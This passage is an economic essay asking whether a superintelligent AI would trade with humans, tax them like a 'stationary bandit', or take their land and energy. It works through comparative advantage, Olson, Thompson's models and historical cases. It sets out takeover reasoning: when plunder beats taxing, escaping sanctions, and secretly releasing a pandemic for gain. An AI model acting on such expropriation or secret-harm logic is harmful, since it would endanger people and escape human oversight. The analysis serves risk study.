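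The theorem of comparative advantage assumes that Freedonia can only trade with Sylvania or ignore it, and that both countries survive and keep their workers and land either way. Those assumptions are reasonable for nations at peace. Without them, the theorem still shows that trade is better than isolation, but not that it is the stronger side's best option.

Conquest would not change the best division of labor. After occupying Sylvania, Freedonia would still do well to have Sylvanians make hotdogs, but it would only need to give them enough to keep them working. Comparative advantage determines who should make what, while whether the workers benefit depends on their ability to refuse the work.

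Trade and conquest can also go together. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal tender. The colonists still took most of the land. Yudkowsky remarks that Native Americans' labor was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

### When taking pays better than trading

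Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds the possibility of expropriation, which the theorem leaves out. In Armstrong's example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. Both gain, but the AI would gain more by seizing the 10,000 joules the person used for the video, because it could make 500 videos with them.

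Driving a harder bargain would not gain the AI much more. The person won't sell a video for less than one hamburger, so the AI has to use at least 5 joules and can save at most 15, while taking the person's energy would gain it 10,000 joules.

In general, trade can never be worth more to the agent than the resources it would have used to make the same goods itself. If theft takes no resources and always succeeds, trade is better than theft only when people produce more with their resources than the agent would. People would then have an absolute advantage, which contradicts the starting assumption that the agent has the absolute advantage in everything.

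If a failed theft meant losing only the trade, the AI would be risking 10 joules to gain 10,000, so it would try to steal whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. Armstrong says it would try at 1 in 50,000 against someone who makes a hundred videos a day, but if failure meant losing that day's trade, his figures give 1 in 1,000 there too. An AI ten times as efficient at making both goods would save only 1 joule by trading, so it would try at any chance above 1 in 10,000.

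Armstrong concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some other protection, but that the trade itself does not protect them. Few nations, by contrast, are better than their neighbors at everything, and none by as large a margin as a superintelligent AI would have over humans. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time to win over and rebuild. War would also damage the invader, whose own citizens might oppose it.

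### Workers who cost more than they earn

Even an agent that never stole might not pay people enough to live on. If a machine can do a person's daily work for $1, no employer will pay her more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in something, and somebody would hire her at a low enough wage. But if a day's food and shelter cost $5, the job will not keep her alive. Machines might also make food and shelter cheaper, so her survival depends on whether their cost falls faster than her wage. If it fell to 50 cents a day while she still earned $1, she could manage.

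*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly criticizes near-term forecasts. Comparative advantage implies that some human labor will keep some value, but it does not determine wages, the number of jobs, or who receives the gains.

Yudkowsky uses horses as an example. The United States had about 20 million horses around 1912 and about 4.5 million in 1959. Our World in Data estimates that horse numbers have fallen since 1890 by about 40 percent worldwide and 90 percent in Europe. Horses were still better at pulling things than at anything else, but motor vehicles had made pulling worth less than the cost of keeping a horse. Owners could reduce the population without slaughter by breeding fewer horses.

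Horses lost out mainly because they needed stables on urban land and a great deal of human attention, both of which had more profitable uses. Food was less of a problem because calories were becoming cheaper at the time, as the economist Noah Smith (2024) points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

The comparison with horses is imperfect because horses owned nothing, never agreed to work, and could not learn to drive the vehicles that replaced them. People own land and savings, and for now they also own the AI systems, so many could live without wages. But an agent that could take their property would leave them in much the same position as the horses. The number of horses in the United States has since recovered to about 6.65 million, partly because people enjoy riding them, but an indifferent agent would have no such fondness for humans.

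### Limits on the amount of AI

Smith offers the best-known defense of the argument. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks people could still have plentiful, well-paid jobs if something limited the total amount of AI without also limiting people. The most likely limit is computing power, which AI needs and people do not.

In his example, some amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

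Some readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, raising the value of its best uses. That could happen, but it isn't guaranteed. If the valuable engineering work ran out and the best remaining use of the compute needed for an appointment was worth $10, an AI appointment would cost $10. The human doctor, whose appointment is a fifth as good, could then charge only about $2.

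Salib and Goldstein apply the same idea to an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than humans can, but doing so would take compute away from finding primes. It might therefore hire people to do the maintenance and offer them in return something it can produce with little compute, such as a vaccine formula. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI would always have a better use for its compute, so this kind of trade could continue long after it had surpassed people at everything.

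A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* objects that an AI, unlike a person, has no fixed capacity for work. A person who wanted to compute primes would need other people to grow food, because one person can do only so much. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI could copy itself and would not run short of time, but every copy needs chips and electricity.

Whether the agent would have a reason to hire people depends largely on whether it is short of AI chips or energy. People don't need AI chips to live, so an agent short of chips has a reason to hire them. They do need energy, and an agent short of energy would use less by doing the maintenance itself than by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then want to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable agent might escape this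 shortage by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource.

Smith concedes the same exception. If people could make more compute just by using more energy, it might make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI. He doubts it is that simple, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. But this is evidence about how humans make chips. A superintelligence might find a much easier way to turn energy and land into compute, and people would then have to compete with it for the resources they need to live.

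Markets have already produced milder versions of this. Farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for export may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. About two years later, Smith reposted his essay and wrote in a new preface that the danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy". He now wants laws to limit how much land and energy data centers can use.

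Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, and he assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. He lists as a separate worry that AI will demand to own itself, so his argument is mainly about an economy that humans still govern. An uncontrollable superintelligence might have the same reasons to hire people, but no government could stop it from taking their energy.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as an AI becomes more capable, because its time and compute have better uses. This holds if the AI improves faster at its main task than at the work it gives to humans. Suppose server maintenance takes an hour of computing in which the AI could find 100 primes. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, a person who does the maintenance saves it enough computing time to find 1,000. If it also becomes ten times better at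 maintenance, she saves it enough time to find 100, as before. But if the AI can convert her land and energy into compute, those resources are now worth ten times as many primes to it.

People might have other things to sell. Salib and Goldstein note that an agent could buy land or materials from them, since fighting might destroy what it wanted, but this trade would end once the agent had bought everything it could use. Humans might also stay better than AI at a few tasks for longer than expected, perhaps because the training data are hard to get. An AI trained on human writing might prefer some work to be done by humans, in which case it would not be wholly indifferent to them.

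### Why people do not trade with insects

Critics often point out that people don't trade with ants. They take what they want from ants or ignore them, and a superintelligence might treat humans the same way. Defenders answer that people don't trade with insects because insects can't understand an offer or make and keep an agreement, not because they are weak. People would gladly give mosquitoes cattle blood in exchange for an end to bites and malaria, and the mosquitoes would get an easier meal, but nobody can explain the offer to them. Humans can understand offers and keep agreements, so a superintelligence could trade with them however weak they were.

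This is a good reply to the claim that a great difference in power makes trade impossible, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would choose to trade. If mosquitoes could negotiate, people might have to choose between feeding them for $1 billion a year and exterminating them for a single payment of $20 billion. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, feeding them forever would cost the equivalent of $10 billion today, so feeding them would be cheaper. With a factor of 0.99, it would cost the equivalent of $100 billion, and extermination would be cheaper.

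Defenders correctly add that progress would not necessarily favor extermination, because it could also make blood cheaper. If both costs halved, the choice would stay the same. The outcome therefore depends on the relative cost of the two options, which the ability to communicate does not determine.

The mosquitoes would also be offering to stop doing harm, which would give them leverage, as the ability to retaliate would. People who could not hurt a superintelligence would have only their work and property to offer. They might also be unable to carry out its instructions even if they understood them, just as an ant that understood English would still be bad at accounting.

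### Wages when AI can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation would affect wages. It divides human work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so more machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but automation also crowds people into fewer tasks. Wages depend on whether the stock of machines and other capital grows fast enough to offset this crowding.

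If human tasks have some maximum complexity, machines eventually do them all. Production then no longer depends on scarce human work, and a worker earns only what a machine would for the same job. Korinek and Suh simulate two scenarios, in which this takes 20 years and 5 years. Output grows about ten times as fast as with ordinary automation, but wages collapse. According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over the last task.

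Wages can keep rising forever if tasks have no maximum complexity and enough very hard ones remain. Society could also support wages by reserving some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Scarce minerals and other fixed resources worsen the outlook, because growth eventually stalls and wages collapse as well. Smith describes the bad outcome as a large but partial collapse, in which people can no longer charge extra for their skills but never become obsolete.

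Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, AI ends up doing every essential kind of work, sometimes alongside people. If some essential work were left to humans alone, the amount they could do would stay the same while AI's output grew, and this would limit the economy's growth. People may keep some less essential jobs to themselves, such as those in hospitality or the arts. This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which allows a country to trade and still make both goods, as Freedonia did.

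In Restrepo's model, people earn no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Total wages still don't fall below what they were before such AI existed, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce things as they used to. But wages shrink toward zero as a share of all income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54, compared with 10^28 for ten billion brains at the higher figure.

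The zone without AI is the same as the option of isolation in Ricardo's theorem, and it too depends on people keeping their resources. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that total income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labor. An agent that could expropriate people would take away both the zone and the rent from their land.

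Both models are about income. Neither includes theft, and the workers in them survive however little they earn. The models are still indirectly relevant to survival, since people with no property, savings or public support would die if wages fell below the cost of living. Restrepo's results also suggest that an indifferent agent would lose little by doing without human labor. As compute grows, that loss becomes a negligible share of what the agent could produce.

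### What people's work would have to be worth

Good wages can even weaken the agent's reason to keep people alive. If Freedonia is so large that it always makes some of both goods, competition among its buyers will push the price of a hotdog up to 2.25 buns, the number it gives up to make one itself. Sylvania then gets the whole gain from trade, and Freedonia would lose nothing if Sylvania disappeared. Likewise, the agent benefits from keeping people alive only if it pays them less than their work saves it.

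Suppose a worker saves the agent $10 worth of compute a day, and the food, land and energy she needs would be worth $6 a day to it in other uses. The agent gains up to $4 a day by supporting her. If better chips reduce the value of her work to $5, or new uses for land and energy raise the cost of her upkeep to $11, the agent gains more by taking those resources, even though she still has a comparative advantage. The agent also has no economic reason to support people who cannot work, although it might feed children if it expected to need their work later.

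Comparative advantage refutes the claim that people would have nothing to offer if they were worse at everything. If their property were secure and they could live on it, they could gain from trading with a superintelligence that was better at every task, and they could refuse any deal that made them worse off. But the theorem assumes that their property is secure, so it gives no reason to expect that it would be.

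## An agent that taxes instead of destroying

Even if the agent could take whatever it liked from people, it might choose to take only part. A thief who expects to come back has a reason to leave his victims enough to keep producing, and economists have used this reasoning to explain why conquerors so often governed people they could have robbed. The same reasoning might lead a superintelligence to tax humanity instead of destroying it.

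### Roving and stationary bandits

The best-known version of the argument is in the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who divided up much of China in the 1920s. Warlords taxed the people in their territory heavily and kept much of the money. Feng also hunted down bandits and defeated the large roving army of one known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits left after robbing them.

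According to Olson, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A "stationary bandit", who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out, can take a regular share and leave people a reason to go on working. He also gains by forbidding murder and paying for public works, since dead or idle subjects pay no taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

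Suppose that people would produce 100 a year if they could keep all of it, and that every percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. A tax of 20 percent brings in 16, one of 50 percent brings in 25, and one of 80 percent brings in 16, so the ruler chooses 50 percent. His subjects then produce 50 and keep 25. They would have nothing under roving bandits, and 100 if nobody robbed them. Olson acknowledges that the self-interest that makes a bandit settle down also makes him take as much as he can, and that there is no natural limit to how much he will want if he wants armies and monuments.

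The comparison with roving bandits makes the ruler look better than he is, and it doesn't apply well to a superintelligence. Feng protected his subjects from something worse. A superintelligence would provide little such protection to people who already have working governments, so for them the relevant figure is closer to the 100.

Restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. If a mill is worth 50 and yields 10 a year in taxes, a ruler who expects to stay for more than five years gains by leaving it alone, while one who expects to fall next year does better to seize it. Olson writes that a ruler with no stake in future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one. So Olson thinks subjects who shout "long live the king" have good reason to mean it.

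Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. The objection is weaker for an indifferent agent, which would have no ideological quarrel with its subjects, but it is serious for an agent that wanted to punish people, as Roko's basilisk does.

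### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Eastern Congo has provided an unusually good test of Olson's argument. The Congolese government lost direct control of much of the region in the 1990s, and hundreds of armed groups moved in. One of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It had an anthem, took censuses, punished theft, and collected a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults. It also taxed business turnover at 10 percent, a rate set to compete with the state's.

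*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses yearly data on armed groups in 650 places from 1995 onward to study how they responded when the price of a local mineral jumped. In 2000, partly because Sony's new PlayStation used coltan, the price of the ore rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Coltan is too bulky for miners to hide, so armed groups took control of the mines, taxed the output, and protected the miners. Miners can easily hide a day's gold, so when its price rose sharply, especially after 2006, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they sold work permits, taxed people and markets, and built administrations to collect the revenue.

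So armed groups do turn to collecting taxes when there is something worth taxing. Households acquired more possessions, and did better on balance, under local militias or Congolese army units, but not under armed groups from outside. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to the groups' goals, since the militias were partly trying to serve the population. An indifferent agent would be more like the outside groups.

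A follow-up study, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tested the part of the theory about time horizons. By 2009, armed groups were taxing and protecting many remote villages. An international military operation then permanently stopped them from collecting taxes in some of these villages. The study found that the same groups began violently robbing those villages, which they had refrained from doing only while they expected to keep control.

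This is a problem for anyone who hopes to weaken a superintelligence gradually, because an operation that threatens the agent's future income from people without removing its power to rob them could cause the plunder it was meant to prevent. The evidence doesn't cover bandits who have no use for their subjects, however. All these groups needed people to dig. If they had owned machines that could find and extract the ore without people, they would have had much less reason to protect miners and no reason to run courts for the miners' families.

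### Sanctions and flight

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this tradition to superintelligence in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines an indifferent agent that wants to make paperclips and needs human-owned zinc to make them. He considers four situations and argues that in each the agent has some reason not to take everything.

In the first case, humans can still punish the agent. It moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing, or they can recover the zinc and impose a penalty such as a fine, a limit on its electricity, or the loss of its internet access. The agent prefers successful theft to trade and trade to punishment, so it buys the zinc if it expects humans to respond. They will respond only if punishing the theft harms them less than the theft does. If a theft harms them by 50 and a sanction harms them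 by 20, the threat is credible and the agent trades. If the sanction harms them by 60, the agent steals and goes unpunished.

Thompson accepts that humans would tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But the agent could exploit that tolerance. If imposing a sanction harms people by 20 and each theft harms them by only 15, they have no reason to punish any one theft considered alone, yet a hundred thefts would harm them by 1,500. People could punish the early thefts at a loss to deter later ones, provided the agent believed they would keep doing so.

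In the second situation, the agent is too strong for any government to sanction, but equally strong rivals control other regions, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The agent can steal everything, which drives people away for good, or it can "skim", which leaves them enough to make staying worthwhile. A sufficiently patient agent skims. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

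The threat of people leaving can limit what an agent takes only if they are able to leave, and an agent that can ignore every human government could presumably also close its borders. People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it has less use for zinc, is more benevolent, or is better at stealing. Even then, competition protects people only up to the value of what they bring with them, as with the agents that bid for human help in Mohseni's model.

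### A monopolist with a lasting interest

Thompson's third situation is closest to the usual picture of a superintelligence. One agent controls everything, and people can neither punish it nor leave. In the model, they make no choices. The agent can trade for zinc, take all of it, or tax it. Taking everything leaves people with less ability and less reason to produce, so the agent can take less in later years.

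An agent that plunders people gets S in the first year and, having ruined them, only s in each later year. An agent that taxes them gets T every year. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and plunder is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the agent taxes if δ is at least (S − T)/(S − s). If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, that threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plunder 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plunder 110.

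In this situation the agent never trades, however patient it is. Thompson assumes that buying zinc is worth less to the agent than taxing people, or even than taking what remains after their ruin, because it would have to pay for the zinc. Comparative advantage therefore plays a much smaller role here than its defenders usually give it. Thompson uses it in a footnote to explain why the agent would leave the zinc to people, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay them.

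Thompson thinks a superintelligence is likely to be patient enough, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But an agent that expects to live for a long time may not expect to keep control of its subjects. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 saw a 35 percent chance each year of losing its hold on people, whatever it did. It would value next year's taxes at only about 64 percent of this year's, which is below the threshold, so it would plunder its subjects, as the Congolese groups did.

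Even a patient agent with a secure hold on people might have better investments. In the example, plunder brings in an extra 60 this year and loses 30 in every later year. If the agent could invest that 60 at a return of more than 50 percent a year, it would earn more than the lost 30, and plunder would be the better choice however patient the agent was. Returns of that size are extraordinary in the human economy, but a superintelligence that could build factories which built more factories might get them for a while. Such returns could not continue forever on a finite planet, but there might be nobody left to tax by the time they fell.

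Thompson adds that the agent might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. It could fix its tax rates, or promise a legal process before it took anything. Rulers have done this, but Olson points out that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because by definition no judge in the country can overrule him. People who doubted the agent's promise would invest less, so the agent would gain less by making it. A superintelligence might be able to bind itself in ways that kings could not, but this would help only if it could also convince people that it had done so.

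Thompson calls such an agent a "rational autocrat", and accepts that it might equally be a rational slave-owner. It would provide food, health care and education if they increased what it could extract over the long run, and it would avoid torture if torture reduced output. Thompson takes some comfort from this, since the agent's self-interest would protect people against "gratuitous cruelty", but it would not protect them against cruelty that increased output. Past slave-owners had the same interest in keeping their workers productive, and many of them concluded that whipping made people work harder.

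The monopolist delivers only the first of the three outcomes that people might hope for, which is that some humans survive. They are worse off than if the agent had never existed, and the agent decides how many of them there are.

### Refusing to produce without payment

In the last situation, which looks like the worst, the agent is again too strong to punish, and it meets people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. If they have a full storehouse, it will take everything. But they can decide how much to produce before they meet it, and the agent cannot steal goods that don't exist yet.

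Suppose that stealing a full storehouse is worth 100 to the agent, buying the goods is worth 50, and ignoring people to do something else is worth 40. If people produce only enough to live on, stealing it is worth 10, so the agent will not rob them. It can do better than ignoring them only by paying in advance for goods they will make later. That purchase is worth 50β today, where β is the agent's discount factor for the wait, so the agent pays if β is at least 40/50, or 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone. People who have been paid deliver the goods because the agent would take what little they had if they did not.

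Thompson's own payoffs seem to contradict his claim that humanity's position gets progressively worse over his four situations. People who sell on credit, in the last situation, get the highest payoff available to them, the same as in ordinary trade, while people under the monopolist lose part of their output every year and get nothing back. The agent is no weaker in the last situation, but people do better because the model lets them move first and refuse to work, whereas the monopolist's subjects have no moves. If those subjects could refuse to produce anything until the monopolist paid them, it might have to pay too. And if the agent in the last situation could force people to work, as Thompson allows the monopolist to do, refusing would gain them nothing.

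The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a historical study. In the second half of the nineteenth century, trading caravans traveled through west central Africa to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was better armed than the villages it visited, since the villagers could get guns only from the traders. Little prevented a caravan from robbing a village and disappearing toward the coast. Yet by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying Angola with exports worth nearly $4 million a year.

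Leeson worked from the reports of about 20 European travelers, some of whom were traders themselves. They describe villagers who didn't collect rubber or ivory until somebody had paid them. Traders often paid in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which the villagers used up before anybody could take it back. The villagers then took months or years to deliver. A trader who had paid in advance had a reason to keep his debtors alive and to discourage other caravans from attacking them.

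The reports are anecdotal, so we can't tell from them how often caravans chose robbery. But travelers rarely mention this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, and mention it often after Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858. Leeson's explanation is that villagers could keep rubber from robbers by leaving it in the forest, but could not protect themselves from capture that way. Communities whose wealth consisted of people and livestock always had something to steal. They demanded tribute from peaceful traders, which helped cover their losses to robbers, and impatient caravans went on robbing them.

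The method works for goods that only the victims can produce, or that they can produce much more easily than the bandit can. A caravan that wiped out a village would have had to find elephants itself. A superintelligence with capable robots could tap rubber without people's help, and it might want things that people could not keep out of its reach, as was the case with slaves and livestock. People can refuse to mine zinc, but the ore would still be there for the superintelligence to take, as would sunlight and land.

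### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson's condition for taxing rests on an assumption about s. He supposes that an agent which ruins its subjects is left with whatever it can still squeeze out of them, and he ranks this below the tax. But the agent would also have their land, their energy and their materials, and it could put these to its own use. As those uses become more valuable, the agent needs more patience to prefer taxing, if the first haul is still 100 and the tax still 40:

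| What the agent gets each year after ruining people | Discount factor it needs to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 45 | None is high enough |

In the last row, the formula gives 60/55, or about 1.09, and a discount factor cannot exceed 1. Clearing people off the land gives the agent more than the tax in the first year and in every later year, so no amount of patience would make it prefer the tax. If clearing them off took a lot of resources at the start, a more patient agent would have more reason to do it, just as it would have more reason to accept the losses of a war for a permanent gain.

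Olson's rancher likewise guards his cattle against wolves, but sells the pasture if a developer offers him more for it than the herd will ever earn. He might keep a few animals on a hillside where nobody wants to build. An agent could similarly spare part of humanity and go on taxing people in places it had no better use for.

Olson writes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to conquer another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. The lack of a surplus made weaker tribes safer by giving stronger ones less reason to attack. People whose work was useless to a superintelligent agent could be safer for the same reason if it also had no use for their land, but they would be in great danger if it wanted the land.

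North America is the closest historical parallel, because settlers there could replace the people they displaced. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked when settlers bought land from Native Americans and when they took it by force. According to The American Conservative, the answer in their model depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons on one side make a raid more likely, and clear land rights that other tribes recognize make a purchase more likely.

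Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and treaties ceased while battles soared after the Army grew during the Civil War. They considered the standing army that the United States acquired in the 1840s one of the main causes of this shift. Before then, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they had reason to look for a peaceful solution. Afterwards they could leave the fighting, and most of its cost, to the federal government.

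A count of treaties makes the early period look gentler than it was, because the agreements ranged from free exchange to outright theft, as Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) point out in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*. But they agree that power mattered. In 1790 the new republic had little money and no standing army, feared an invasion from Canada, and had Indigenous neighbors who were arguably stronger in battle. The government concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that sending troops against intruding settlers would be fairer and less expensive than fighting a war on their behalf.

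Once that balance had changed, productivity did little to protect the Cherokee. They farmed and used the American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But their fields and a recent gold discovery made the land more valuable, which increased the pressure on them to leave. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed a treaty that was invalid under both Cherokee and American law, and the Army later marched those who remained in Georgia to Oklahoma. This happened before the 1840s, so the standing army of that decade cannot fully explain it. The United States might have let the Cherokee stay and taxed their farms, but it had plenty of settlers who wanted to farm the same land.

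In Michigan, by contrast, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Indigenous people ever moved west, although the government pressed them to go. Carlos and colleagues think they resisted more successfully probably because the soil and climate made settlers less eager for their land. In the model, this means s was low. Their situation is a better guide than the Cherokee's farms to what might protect people from a superintelligence, but that protection depends on the agent having little use for the places where people live. An agent that wanted sunlight or minerals might have a use for every large part of the Earth.

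Nineteenth-century Americans had motives besides revenue. They also had laws, voters and missionaries, and some of them opposed the removal of Native Americans, so we can't tell from their record what incentives alone would have produced. An indifferent agent would lack both the prejudice that made dispossession easier and the scruples that sometimes slowed it.

### Paying the agent to limit the harm

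Thompson also considers a self-sufficient agent with no interest in human resources. It has little reason to steal, but its projects might ruin people's lives as a side effect, as a factory poisons a river. His answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that the victims of pollution can sometimes solve the problem by paying the polluter to stop. Suppose the agent's waste heat destroys crops worth 80 a year and cooling its machines would cost it 10. Any payment between 10 and 80 leaves both sides better off, so if they can easily make and enforce an agreement, they should reach one. Thompson adds that the more harm the agent does, the stronger humanity's incentive to find a way to pay.

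But people would have nothing to pay with, because the case assumes that the agent needs nothing from them. Human money is useful only for buying things from humans, and an agent that does everything for itself has no use for their labor. If it wanted their land or minerals, it would no longer be self-sufficient, and it could take them without making a deal. An offer not to attack its machines would work only if people were able to damage them. Thompson is right that a larger harm makes people more willing to pay. But if the damage rose from 80 to 8 million, they would be desperate to pay and still have nothing that the agent valued at 10.

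The proposal is more promising when the agent is nearly self-sufficient and can avoid the harm with very little loss to itself. If it would lose 0.01 by moving a factory a few miles, people might be able to do some small service worth 0.02 to it. But once the agent had learned that people would reward it for stopping its pollution, it could start to pollute to get more rewards, and they would be dealing with a blackmailer again.

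Predators have bargained with their victims before. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, governments licensed private warships, called privateers, to seize enemy merchant vessels. Leeson and Nowrasteh's *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* describes how the two sides developed a system of ransom and parole that preserved much of the wealth plunder would have destroyed. The system worked when enemies could bargain at little expense and enforce their contracts with each other. The privateer also wanted the ransom money and could spend it when he got home.

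## The objection that a far more capable agent escapes these reasons

Privateers and merchants could bargain because each side had something the other wanted. Many people think a superintelligence would be too powerful to want anything others could offer, so considerations of trade, taxation or retaliation would not restrain it. They may mean that power would change its payoffs until cooperation no longer benefited it, or that power would give it moves the models leave out, such as replacing, deceiving or altering the other players. Or they may mean that nobody could anticipate its reasoning, so human models could not predict what it would do.

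Objections about the agent's payoffs or available moves still use game theory, and the only objection to the usefulness of game theory here is that the agent is unpredictable.

### Changed payoffs and extra moves

Mohseni's leverage, the gains from trade and Thompson's taxes each restrain the agent only up to some threshold of power, and a powerful enough agent could pass all three thresholds. The same models predict that it would then stop cooperating.

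Extra moves can also remove a player's reason to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 10 a year while both cooperate, and fear of retaliation stops either from taking 15 by defecting. If one player learns to alter the other so that he always cooperates, the first can defect and take 15 every year. If the first player could instead build a machine that always cooperated and used 2 a year in upkeep, it would get 13 a year by defecting against the machine and would no longer need the other player.

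Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it didn't have to pay. He thinks one big reason people haven't taken cows apart is that they can't yet turn the parts into anything more useful than a cow.

Acting in secret is another extra move. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that most AI systems with legal rights would have good reason to obey the law. A critic in the comments gave the example of an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would still be 1.2 times what it has now, so it would go ahead. By Fearon's reasoning, both sides should prefer a settlement in which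 people pay the system not to release the pandemic, but the system cannot ask for the money without revealing its plan.

A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe against a careful ten-year-old can only draw, because she can block every line. It could win if it were able to distract her. Human affairs have no fixed set of moves, so a proof that the agent has no profitable move against people may leave out one that nobody has thought of. Some of these extra moves might help people, though, such as making binding promises that people could check.

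### An agent nobody can predict

A person playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, cannot predict its moves, since she would otherwise play as well as it does. She can still predict that it will contest every pawn and win. Yudkowsky points out that it does this without emotion, because it is good at steering games toward winning positions. A superintelligence might likewise reach a predictable goal by methods nobody foresaw. If its goals conflicted with human ones, people's inability to predict its methods would be a reason to fear it.

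Some people make a stronger objection, that we cannot know even what such an agent would want or how it would pursue it. That claim supports no definite conclusion about what the agent would do. Someone who says that the agent is beyond human understanding, and also that it will certainly take everything, is still relying on a model in which the agent has goals, resources help it achieve them, and nobody can stop it. The hope that it will be too wise to hurt anyone also relies on a model, usually a less explicit one.

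Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related complaint in the comments on Soares's essay. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky had "wildly overconfident psychological models of advanced AI". He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent rather than 99, and still considered that risk unacceptable.

Ignorance of the agent is somewhat more reason for fear than for comfort, because people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, with breathable air, fresh water, food and mild temperatures. An agent that transformed the planet for reasons unrelated to people would probably ruin at least one of these. Christiano considers the side effects of rapid industrialization a more plausible danger than an agent that blocks out the Sun. The argument depends only on the agent changing a great deal, so it barely applies to one that changed almost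 nothing.

Unpredictability also weakens plans that rely on game theory more than it weakens warnings. Building the agent on the grounds that its incentives will restrain it requires predicting its behavior, whereas a serious chance that it would be dangerous is enough to justify waiting.

### Unequal power in Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that men are roughly equal in strength because the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Nobody can therefore safely ignore everybody else, and the fear of death inclines people to make peace. Even the strongest man has to sleep and has only one body. An agent with copies of itself in many places might have nothing to fear from a plot or an alliance, in which case it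 would lack this motive for peace.

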